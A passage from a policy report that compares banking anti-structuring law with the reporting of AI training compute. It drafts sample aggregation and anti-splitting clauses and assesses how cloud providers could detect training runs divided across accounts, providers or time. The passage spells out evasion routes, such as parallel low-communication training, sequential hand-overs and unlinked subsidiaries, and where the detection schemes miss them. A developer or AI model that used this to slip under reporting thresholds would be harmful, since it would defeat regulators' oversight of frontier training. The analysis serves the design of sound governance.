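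Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports but argued that he hadn't known this was a crime. The penalties at that time applied to people "willfully violating" the Act, and the Court decided by five votes to four that prosecutors therefore had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that the offence already required an intent to evade reports, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant something more.

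The majority also doubted that structuring was so obviously wrong that anyone would know it was illegal. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she feared a cash report would lead to a tax audit. Others might avoid reports because they feared burglars or wanted to hide their wealth from a former spouse. In dissent, Justice Blackmun replied that anyone who deliberately avoids a report already knows that the government regulates cash. He thought the shopkeeper might not be guilty if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. He also warned that the decision reopened the gap Congress had closed in 1986.

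The effect on prosecutions was immediate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, investigators had generally collected no evidence on whether defendants knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. People who had already lost at trial began asking courts to overturn their convictions. In September 1994 Congress gave the offence its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reports.

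The drafter of a compute offence should also avoid the word "willfully" because, if the offence required knowledge of illegality, a lawyer's opinion that the arrangement was lawful could become a defence. The majority in Ratzlaf noted that a defendant might disprove an intent to break the law by showing good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice. This hardly mattered to Ratzlaf himself, since a gambler carrying cash rarely has a legal opinion, but an AI company would almost certainly get one before dividing a training run among five subsidiaries.

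### What each rule reaches

A customer who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks on the same day to avoid a report has committed a crime. If none of the banks knows about the others, none has to report and none has done anything wrong. Similarly, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a bank doesn't add together deposits of $9,900 made on different days, but the customer may still be structuring.

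The aggregation rule requires a bank to act only on what it knows. The customer's motive doesn't matter, so the bank must report an honest customer who happens to make two large deposits just as it would a launderer. Structuring is an offence by the customer, even if no bank knows the total. But the offence gives the authorities no information by itself, and it can only deter until someone discovers the split and proves why the customer did it. Banks must also file a separate suspicious activity report if they have reason to suspect structuring and the transactions total at least $5,000, which partly links the two rules.

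### Counting people who act together

Neither of these rules makes several customers responsible for reporting their combined total, but US securities law does this for investors who act together. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the holding. Under section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, two or more people who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell the shares count as one person. Five investors who each own 2% and agree to buy together must therefore disclose their combined 10%. They don't need a common owner or a written contract to count as a group, and courts can infer an agreement from their behavior.

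The group rule puts the duty on people who know the total because they planned it together. A similar rule would be useful for compute, where the hardest case under California's SB 53 is five sister companies that each do part of the training of one model. A law could treat people or companies that act together to train a model as one developer. The five companies would then be responsible for all 2 × 10^26 operations, whether they shared a parent company or only had an agreement. A company that fine-tunes another developer's published model would not be part of a group, because it made no plan with that developer.

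Commodities law reverses FinCEN's presumption by counting commonly owned companies together until they qualify as separate. A trader must generally count the positions of any company in which it owns at least 10% toward its own limits on speculative futures positions. The trader can leave them out if the company trades independently and meets a list of conditions, such as not sharing its trading decisions with the trader.

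### A compute version of each rule

A literal copy of the bank aggregation rule would be useless for compute because of its one-day window. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a customer would need about 2.9 million of them to perform 10^26 operations in a day. An illustrative clause for providers could read:

> A provider must treat separate computing purchases as one purchase if it knows, or its records show, that they are made by or on behalf of the same person and total more than 10^26 FLOP within any 18 months. Companies under common control count as one person unless they show the provider that they operate independently. The provider must report the total, including purchases made before it learned of the connection.

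The reference to records goes a little further than the casino rule, and the presumption about companies comes from commodities law. The last sentence departs from FinCEN's 2012 guidance, which has banks add transactions together only from the time they discover the connection. That works for a business that deposits cash every day, but a training run ends. If five affiliates trained a model in turn at one provider, and the provider discovered the connection after the third part, it would count only the last two parts, or 8 × 10^25 operations, and would never file a report.

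The matching offence could read:

> No person may divide a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP among accounts, companies, providers or periods of time for the purpose of preventing a report that this law would otherwise require. No person may attempt this or knowingly assist it. A developer that reports the whole run to the authority before training begins does not commit this offence.

The last sentence, which has no equivalent in banking law, gives an honest developer with five providers an easy way to protect itself. The ban on assisting would cover a broker or salesperson who suggested the split. Banking offers a precedent for this, since prosecutors charged the casino employee who escorted Ratzlaf to the banks.

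If a developer splits the run of 2 × 10^26 operations equally among five accounts at one provider, the aggregation clause covers them if they are all in the developer's name. It also covers accounts held by five affiliates, as long as the provider's records connect them. A single bank account that pays all five bills would be good evidence of a connection, as would the same engineers logging in to all five accounts.

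With five separate providers, the aggregation clause produces no report, even if the developer signs every contract in its own name. Nothing in the wording can fix this as long as the duty depends on what one company knows. (Two resellers of the same provider's chips are an easier case. FinCEN's ruling on money-transfer agents suggests making the upstream provider responsible for the total if it knows of both contracts, though the law would have to define resellers as its agents.)

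The offence clause covers all these arrangements, including accounts under five unrelated names at five providers, whether the parts run at the same time or in turn. If the developer has reported the run, there is no offence and the authority already has the information it needs. If it hasn't, a prosecutor who learns about the run has to show that the parts belonged to one model and that the developer split the run to prevent a report.

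### Where compute differs from cash

A longer window catches slower runs, but also more customers who aren't training anything reportable. The table shows how many H100s a customer would have to rent continuously, at 40% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations within each window.

| Window | H100s rented throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.9 million |
| 100 days | 29,000 |
| 12 months | 8,000 |
| 18 months | 5,300 |

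A 100-day window would miss the slow version of the five-part run even if all five parts were at one provider, because 11,700 chips perform only 4 × 10^25 operations in that time. A 12-month window would catch it, at about 1.5 × 10^26. But it would still miss a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over 18 months, so the illustrative clause uses 18 months. That longer window also makes any company renting 5,300 H100s for a year and a half reportable, which would cost the company roughly $140–210 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. There can't be very many such customers, so a regulator could probably look at each one, but some of them would be running chatbots or weather simulations rather than training models.

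Cash rules avoid this problem because a bank doesn't have to know what the money is for. A compute clause can do the same by counting every rented chip-hour, as the clause above does. The report then shows only that a customer used a lot of computing, and the authority has to ask what it was for. A developer that trained two separate models with 8 × 10^25 operations each would be reported even though neither model exceeded the threshold. Counting only training would remove many of these false alarms, but providers would then have to recognise when their customers are training models.

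Purpose is also harder to prove for compute, because AI developers have good commercial reasons to use several providers. They may choose providers for price or chip supply, or want to keep working when one has an outage. People seldom have a good commercial reason to take $9,500 to each of five banks, yet even with cash, the bank examiners' manual warns against assuming that two deposits of $9,900 in one week are structuring. The parts of a split run also need not be suspiciously close to the threshold, since each of the five parts is only 40% of it.

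A prosecutor would therefore need evidence from inside the company, such as messages about avoiding reports, or a decision to turn down a cheaper offer from one provider that could have supplied the whole run. Mixed motives would be common. A developer might choose five providers for price and also be pleased that none of them will report it. The law would have to specify whether avoiding a report must be the main purpose or just one of several purposes. The exemption for developers that report the whole run helps because a company that bought from five providers for price alone would lose little by filing, and its failure to file would count against it.

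The offence is weakest against foreign customers, who were the main concern of the cloud proposal. US prosecutors can charge a foreign developer, but they may never get its managers into court or collect a fine. The aggregation clause avoids this problem because it binds the American provider, but it fails when the customer uses five providers. A foreign developer that splits its run that way could therefore escape both rules.

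US banking law suggests a partial remedy. The Treasury may require banks to ask certain business customers for copies of reports those customers have already filed on earlier transactions involving the same money. A similar rule could require American compute providers to ask large customers how much training a model has already had and where else they are training it. A foreign developer would then have to disclose the total or lie to the provider, and a provider that discovered the lie could cut off the developer without waiting for a court.

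## The argument that providers could detect a divided run

An aggregation rule or a ban on splitting is of little use unless someone can detect the split. Several researchers have argued since 2023 that compute providers could do this, mostly from records they already keep.

### What billing records show

A provider that charges by the chip-hour already records how many chip-hours each customer uses. Heim and colleagues think customers would find this record very hard or impossible to falsify. They are less confident that a provider can tell who is behind an account, because a customer can fake much of the identifying data, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses.

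Egan and Heim want providers to watch these totals as they grow and to set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the reporting threshold. In the five-provider example, each provider's total reaches 40% of the threshold, so no warning goes off. If the same run were split across four providers, each total would reach 50% and set off the first warning.

A customer at 40% of the threshold might still attract attention. Egan and Heim expected a few customers to be far above the threshold and nearly everyone else far below it, because frontier training takes so much more compute than other work. If that is still true, a provider has few customers in between and could ask each one what it is doing. This wouldn't help detect a run split into a hundred parts, each at 2% of the threshold.

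Egan and Heim also mention in a footnote that developers use compute on experiments and repeated attempts, so their total use may be two to four times what the final training run takes. For the example run, that would be 4 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that rented all of it would need five to nine providers to stay below the threshold at each, compared with three for the final run alone. Counting every chip-hour makes splitting harder, but it also overstates the size of honest developers' training runs. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could have a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

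For runs spread over several providers, Egan and Heim suggest that the providers compare records using private set intersection, which would reveal little about other customers. This cryptographic method lets two parties learn which entries appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department (Heim and Egan, 2023), applies the method to splitting. Providers would learn only whether a customer approaching the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere.

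This would catch the five-provider run only if the lists included customers at 40% of the threshold, which is a generous reading of "approaching". The method also relies on matching names or other identifiers, so it would miss five subsidiaries with different names, as a shared register would.

Heim and Egan's comment also proposes a method that doesn't depend on names. Every six months, providers would tell the department how much compute they had contracted to each region, including use below the threshold. Five shell companies in one country would add to the same figure. A sudden demand for 58,500 chips would probably stand out in a country that had rented few before, but not in one with a large AI industry, and the figure wouldn't show which customers were responsible. Heim and Egan think this could also ease the antitrust problem, because the information would go only from companies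 to the government.

### Five assumptions

These proposals describe what providers could record and share, but they don't specify which jobs to add together. Seferis and Fist do, in a paper published in March 2026 in the proceedings of a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It is the most detailed argument so far that detection is feasible, and it rests on five assumptions:

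1. Fewer than ten providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record the chips each job uses, how long it runs, the speed of the links between servers, the data entering and leaving, and the energy consumed, all without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so they know which customer runs which job.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central authority.
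5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The assumption about recording is the safest, because Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. Later sections cover how many providers there are and how well they know their customers. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't significant, though they also say that having few makes it easier to share reports.

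The assumption that providers share reports is the furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist describe such sharing as only partly implemented and expect the main obstacles to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate. They suggest that reports could use customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. This would work only if every provider used the same identifier for the same customer. Otherwise, the authority would have no way to connect different providers' reports about the same developer.

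Seferis and Fist count the scheme as a success if it makes a secret training run take three years or more, which is a more realistic aim than making secret training impossible. They assume that by then other developers will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a developer that spent three years on a run would finish with a model that others could train with about a twenty-seventh of the compute.

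### How the two algorithms work

The first algorithm sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If a customer declares that a job is training, the algorithm classifies it as training. Otherwise it checks whether the job reaches set limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between its servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training, and a job that reaches none counts as non-training.

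Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations as the limit on the total, a hundredth of the US reporting threshold, so that the screen also picks up small parts of a larger run. A developer would have to divide the example run into more than 200 parts to keep each one below that limit. Each part would still cost about $1.4 to $2.1 million, but ordinary businesses also spend that much on computing. A company that rents 80 H100s for a year, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, reaches 10^24 operations whatever it uses them for. The screen therefore misses few parts of a run but also flags many unrelated jobs.

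The limit on link speed flags even more jobs. Seferis and Fist would set it at about the speed of the best connections between AI chips, and even a small cluster can have connections that fast. The algorithm as written classifies any job that reaches this limit as potential training, however little computing it does.

The second algorithm takes one customer's identity and a list of that customer's current and planned jobs. It keeps the jobs that might be training and goes through every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the last. Within each period, it adds up the compute used by jobs that follow one another, by jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and by both kinds combined. If any of these sums reaches the legal threshold for total operations, or a limit on operations per second, it marks the customer for inspection.

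The argument depends heavily on the limit on operations per second, which Seferis and Fist want set low enough that nobody who stays under it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, the output of about 1,070 H100s at peak speed, or 2,670 at 40% utilisation. The table applies this limit, counted at peak speed, and the 10^26 threshold to several ways of dividing the example run.

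| Arrangement (illustrative) | Names on the accounts | Highest total the algorithm finds | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts, in turn or at the same time, at least 11,700 chips each | Five | 4 × 10^25 | Above limit | Inspection |
| A hundred parts at the same time, 585 chips each, exchanging much data | One | 2 × 10^26 | Above limit | Inspection |
| A hundred parts at the same time, 585 chips each, exchanging much data | A hundred | 2 × 10^24 | Below limit | None |
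| A hundred parts at the same time, 585 chips each, exchanging almost no data | One | 2 × 10^24 | Below limit | None |

### Three claims for the method

Seferis and Fist support their three claims about their algorithms by reasoning through possible scenarios. They report no experiment, so the paper does not show how often the algorithms would be right on a real provider's jobs.

They claim that the first algorithm works even against a customer that disguises its jobs, because a disguise can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is convincing for total operations and operations per second, which a provider can estimate from the bill. It is weaker for link speed, because training methods that communicate less reduce the speed a run needs. But a job that stays below the link-speed limit still counts as potentially training if it reaches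 either of the other limits.

The next claim is that the second algorithm catches sequential splits. This is the strongest part of the argument, because the limit on operations per second applies to each account separately. A developer that trains on 58,500 chips at one provider and then moves to the next far exceeds the limit at both, whatever name it uses. Training slowly enough to stay under the limit wouldn't help either, because a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take six years at that rate if the provider counts the operations actually performed.

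An inspector who looked at one of these accounts would still find only a job below the reporting threshold, and would have to ask where else the customer was training the model. Seferis and Fist do not specify what an inspection would include, so a law would have to give inspectors the power to ask this and require customers to answer.

Seferis and Fist say the algorithm catches parallel splits unless the parts can train almost independently. They expect the other splits to be detectable because their parts would exchange large amounts of data. Training normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so a provider could treat a job as suspicious if it looks like training but sends out a lot of data. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals.

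The proposed limit on data exchange is the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, and receives a million updates during training. Sending every update in full would transfer two million terabytes. A limit a thousand times lower, at 2,000 terabytes, would catch a method that reduces communication 500-fold, because that method would still send 4,000 terabytes. It would miss a method that reduces communication 10,000-fold, which would send 200 terabytes. Regulators would therefore have to keep adjusting the limit as training methods improve.

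### Who counts as one customer

The second algorithm can't add anything up without a customer's identity, so it works only if someone has already linked the developer's accounts. Seferis and Fist rely on their assumption about KYC checks for this, but such checks can identify five subsidiaries accurately without linking them to each other. Heim and colleagues treat linking accounts to real people and companies as work still to be done.

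The limit on operations per second makes up for this only when the parts are large, and it quickly becomes less effective as the number of unlinked accounts grows. A run of 10^26 operations takes three years on one account that stays just under the limit. On two such accounts working in parallel, it takes 18 months, which is too short a delay for the scheme to count as a success. The algorithm would compare the two accounts only if it had data showing that they had the same owner.

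One response is to stop relying on customers' names. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty. They say a verifier should assume that all of a cloud provider's customers may be working together for one actor, who could split a large job among them in sequence or in parallel. They therefore think a verifier is unlikely to recognise training by the number of chips a job uses.

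The assumed opponent is a government with a great deal of money and control over its own companies. A private developer would find it much harder to set up dozens of supposedly independent customers, so the assumption is probably too pessimistic for most domestic reporting laws. It is more reasonable for foreign customers, some of whom might have a government's help.

If a verifier does make this assumption, it learns very little from adding up all the accounts. A provider with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10^26 operations every 29 days, so the total would always be over the threshold. Scher and Thiergart propose that the provider instead show what its chips were doing, for example by having a trusted data centre repeat some of the work, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. The provider in this example would have to account for about 92% of its chip-hours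 in a year to rule out a run of 10^26 operations. If five such providers might be sharing a run, together they would have to account for more than 98%. This method requires no information about ownership, but it is far more intrusive than reading a bill, and Scher and Thiergart note that many of the mechanisms they describe need years of development.

### The price in false alarms

Seferis and Fist accept that their method will flag customers who aren't training anything. They would rather have some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous training run, and they think the burden is tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training.

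The method would flag more customers than that reasoning suggests. A frontier run costs about $100 million by their own figure, but the limit on operations per second applies to anyone with about 1,070 H100s, which cost roughly $19 to $28 million a year to rent at the prices used earlier. The limit has no minimum duration, so a customer that rented them for one day, at a cost of about $51,000 to $77,000, would also be due for inspection. Companies that run popular chatbots would be on the list permanently. If regulators stretched the period from three years to four, the limit would fall to about 800 chips.

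The list would also grow over time. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. If regulators cut them to a third each year to keep up, the limit would fall from 1,070 H100s to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. Faster chips would lower the limit further.

How much this matters depends on what an inspection involves. Suppose 500 lawful customers around the world rent enough chips to exceed the limit. The five parts of the example run would bring the list to 505. If the provider asks each customer for a written explanation and looks more closely at the few unconvincing answers, 505 inspections are manageable, and a developer that splits its run has to lie five times. If government inspectors look at code, the 500 innocent companies would have good reason to object, and many might move to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues,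 who include Fist, were more cautious about reports to a regulator, warning that even a 5% error rate in recognising types of work might be "prohibitively high" because of the consequences for a customer wrongly reported.

Seferis and Fist are right that inspections are acceptable if the provider starts by asking the customer a question. A regulator could also reduce the number of alarms by applying the limit on operations per second only to accounts that have used at least 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, a customer with 1,070 H100s would then have about 27 days before anyone asked it anything. A developer could still try to keep each part of a sequential run below 10^24 operations, but it would need more than 200 accounts and would have to move the model to a new account about every twelve hours.

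### When the parts barely communicate

Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made of many smaller networks, only some of which process any given piece of text. Researchers have trained such networks separately and then joined them with a short final stage of training. The parts exchange almost no data until that stage, so the second algorithm would not add them together.

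This is true even if every account is in the developer's own name, as the last row of the table shows. The algorithm ignores simultaneous jobs that don't exchange data because otherwise it would flag any large company with many unrelated projects. The simpler rule in Egan and Heim's proposal, which counts everything a customer uses, would catch this run if all the accounts were at one provider or the providers pooled their totals. A regulator could use both methods and accept more false alarms from the simpler one.

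Seferis and Fist add that detection would be harder if the independent parts could also be small, so that a developer could replace one large job with a hundred jobs a hundredth of its size. They doubt that this would work for frontier models. The experiments they cite on low-communication training date from 2023 and 2024 and used four servers with eight chips each to train models of up to about a billion parameters. They recommend that governments follow the research closely and, if such training becomes practical at scale, require chips that can prove what they have computed. They cite an estimate by Heim and colleagues that building the necessary technology into chips and servers would take two to four years, so a government that waited until detection by providers had failed would have no replacement during that time.

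## Experiments in training across separate sites

Seferis and Fist based their doubts about splitting a run into small, loosely connected parts on experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters. Researchers have since trained a model more than seventy times that size over the internet. This and other newer runs give a rough idea of how much efficiency a parallel split would lose, although all were far below the reporting thresholds.

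### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train large models by giving each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and different text to process. At each step, every group calculates how its text should change each parameter, and the groups average these changes so that all the copies stay identical. Each set of changes has one number per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, every group has 140 gigabytes of changes to share after each step.

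A fast home connection of 500 megabits per second takes about 37 minutes to send 140 gigabytes, whereas a training step takes seconds. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used simulations to estimate the link speed needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model across sites, with 26 seconds of computing per step. Ordinary training needed about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps reduced this to 34 gigabits per second, and exchanging them every 300 steps reduced it to 13.

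### How sites can train with few exchanges

Most of the recent work builds on a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. One cycle works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 100, without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from.
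4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the starting model, and the next cycle begins from the result.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a cycle, θₘ is the copy at site m after its separate steps, and there are M sites, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ − θₘ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one and produces a much better model than plain averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiLoCo* that eight workers using the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

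The sites can also compress what they send. Two common methods are to round each number to fewer bits and to send only the largest changes, saving the rest for a later cycle.

A parallel split can still waste compute. Chips may sit idle during the exchanges. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, so the finished model may be worse than one trained at a single site with the same number of operations.

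### Time lost to exchanges

In autumn 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 independent contributors supplied the machines, with up to 14 servers of eight H100s working at once on three continents. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes before exchanging updates with the others. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange typically took under two minutes, so the chips spent 96% of their time computing. When the servers were spread around the world, it typically took nearly eight minutes, and the share fell to 83%.

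*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger run, in which at least 70 participants helped train a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and 16.9 on average. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller.

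The download speed in the report, at most 500 megabits per second, is hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. Each participant had to download up to 20 updates of about 2 gigabytes each, even after compression, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip rather than each server. A server with eight chips would then have had 4 gigabits per second, which is consistent with the 70 seconds. A connection like that is unusual in a home but not in a data centre.

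The same figures suggest that a participant present for the whole run sent about 11 terabytes and received more than 150. A limit on data exchange, like the one in Seferis and Fist's algorithm, should therefore count traffic in both directions.

Google's latest version, described in Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes most of the waiting. A central server collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result while the sites continue training. If one site fails, the others carry on. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres,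 the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

### How much worse the models learn

Idle time is easy to measure, but a change in learning shows up only against a similar model from ordinary training. Charles and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They trained models of nine sizes with both methods, using the same amount of data for each pair, and measured the error in predicting text the models hadn't seen. The table shows how much higher the error was with DiLoCo. (A minus sign means that DiLoCo did better.)

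| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. It should therefore be smaller for a developer that splits the training of a very large model among a few providers than for one that splits it among a hundred.

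Error falls slowly as compute rises, so even these small percentage increases in error can represent a lot of wasted compute. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, the eight-copy model with 2.4 billion parameters reached about the same error as an ordinary run with 20% less compute. For the four-copy model with 10 billion parameters, the figure is about 6%.

The penalty may not disappear in still larger models. The curves fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but in the actual test they did slightly worse. DiLoCo beat ordinary training even with a single copy, so some of its good results come from how it updates the model rather than from splitting. A developer could use that improvement at one site, so comparing split runs with ordinary training understates how much splitting hurts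 performance.

Google's 2026 results are similar. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained as eight separate copies on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. It scored slightly higher than ordinary training on image tasks. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports that mixing two generations of Google's chips did not noticeably harm the model.

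The evidence from Covenant-72B is weaker because nobody trained the same model in an ordinary data centre for comparison. Lidin and colleagues instead compare it with two other models that were trained that way, LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, about 1.5 points above both. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. The researchers acknowledge that the three models used different training data and methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of splitting. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind current frontier models.

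### How far the runs are from the thresholds

The next table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token to compare the largest of these runs with the thresholds.

| Run | Parameters | Copies or sites | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, largest model | 10 billion | Up to 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1/833 | 1/8,333 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion model | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 | 1/333 | 1/3,333 |
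| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/167 | 1/1,667 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 | 1/208 |

In May 2026, Rahman called Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which finished training in November 2024. A run with eight times the compute of Covenant-72B would still reach only about 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of the American ones. The five-provider example, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses more than 400 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

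Covenant-72B combined more sites than the five-provider run would need, but its model and its sites were smaller. A typical participant had eight chips, while each provider in the example would supply 11,700.

Some much larger models have been trained across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the sites are not public. A company that controls its own data centres can connect them with dedicated fibre, so these models are not evidence that low-communication training works at the frontier. They do show that large developers have a strong reason to work on it, since a single site may not have enough electricity.

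Later stages of training may be easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Much of the computing goes into the practice, which sites can do separately. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a global network open to anyone. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from. The cause may have been a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the dispersed sites. This stage matters for reporting because California's SB 53 counts its computing toward a model's total.

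### A rough price for a parallel split

The measured losses can be applied to the example run, which would cost $281–421 million at one provider. In the favourable case, the chips are idle 5.5% of the time, as in Covenant-72B, and the run loses 6% of its learning, as with four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model. In the unfavourable case, the chips are idle 17% of the time, as in the global version of INTELLECT-1, and the run loses 20% of its learning, as with eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

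| Case (illustrative) | Total bill | Extra cost | FLOP at each of five providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | $281–421 million | None | Not applicable |
| Favourable parallel split | $316–474 million | $35–53 million | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Unfavourable parallel split | $423–634 million | $142–213 million | 5 × 10^25 |

These are guesses about a model with a trillion parameters, based on models roughly 14 to 400 times smaller. They leave out engineers' time and the risk that the run fails. Jaghouar and colleagues found that training could become unstable when many servers left at once, and a failed run at the scale of the example would be far more expensive.

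Still, a company that can spend $300 million on a training run could probably afford the extra $35 million. Few developers would spend that much just to avoid paperwork, but some might if the report could lead to a ban or a long delay. A developer that couldn't find 58,500 chips at one provider might have to split the run anyway, in which case avoiding the report would add no cost.

### Whether this undermines compute thresholds

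*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a late 2024 Hyperdimensional article by AI policy writer Dean Ball, discusses rules that make data centres check customers only above a set amount of compute. Ball argued that publishing the amount would tell anyone who wanted to avoid the checks how small to make each part of a training run. He didn't expect the leading American companies to split runs this way and was more worried about other actors.

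Ball was unsure whether developers could divide training among data centres with different owners, how many sites they could use, how close together the sites would have to be, or whether different kinds of chips could work together. The later runs resolved some of these questions at small scale. INTELLECT-1 used machines from 30 contributors on three continents, and Google combined two generations of its own chips. Ball also predicted that the technique would improve because nearly everyone in AI research had a reason to want it, and so far that prediction has held up well.

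*Distributed and Decentralised Training* agrees that the new methods make parallel splits more feasible, but it stresses that a developer still needs as much compute as before, and it leaves open whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. It also distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training by a community with no central coordinator. Covenant-72B is closer to the decentralised kind, while a developer that rents from five providers is doing distributed training.

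Rahman's simulation is closer to Ball's view. It finds that developers could exceed existing training thresholds with dispersed hardware, but at greater cost than in a single data centre. It extrapolates from published experiments by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. It also assumes the developer owns a great many very small sites, so its cost figures don't apply to a few large rented clusters.

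Ball's argument is strong against a threshold that each provider applies to its own customers, but much weaker against one that applies to a developer's total compute. Splitting a run in parallel raises that total, if anything, because the developer has to make up for the learning lost in the split.

### Moving a run from one provider to the next

A sequential split needs none of these methods. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which contain the partly trained model and the optimiser's record of recent updates, so they can resume after a failure. Jaghouar and colleagues resumed INTELLECT-1 from a checkpoint after losing four of twelve servers at once. Developers can resume at another provider in the same way. All the chips in use at any time are in one cluster with fast links, so there are no separate copies to drift apart, and the model learns as much from each operation as it would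 in an undivided run.

A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up about 14 terabytes. Copying it at 5 gigabits per second would take a little over six hours, so the four hand-overs in the example would add about one day to a 100-day run. If each new cluster of 58,500 chips stood idle during the copying, the idle time would cost the developer a total of about $3–4 million.

Getting a new cluster to work properly could cost more. Each day of delay with that many chips costs $2.8–4.2 million, so a week of problems at each of the four new providers would add $79–118 million. A sequential split is therefore not always cheaper than a parallel one, but its extra costs come from logistics, not from unsolved problems in machine learning.

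If low-communication training methods failed at frontier scale, a developer could not split a run among five providers at the same time, but it could still use them one after another, as long as each had 58,500 chips to rent.

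## Tests of whether training can be recognised from outside

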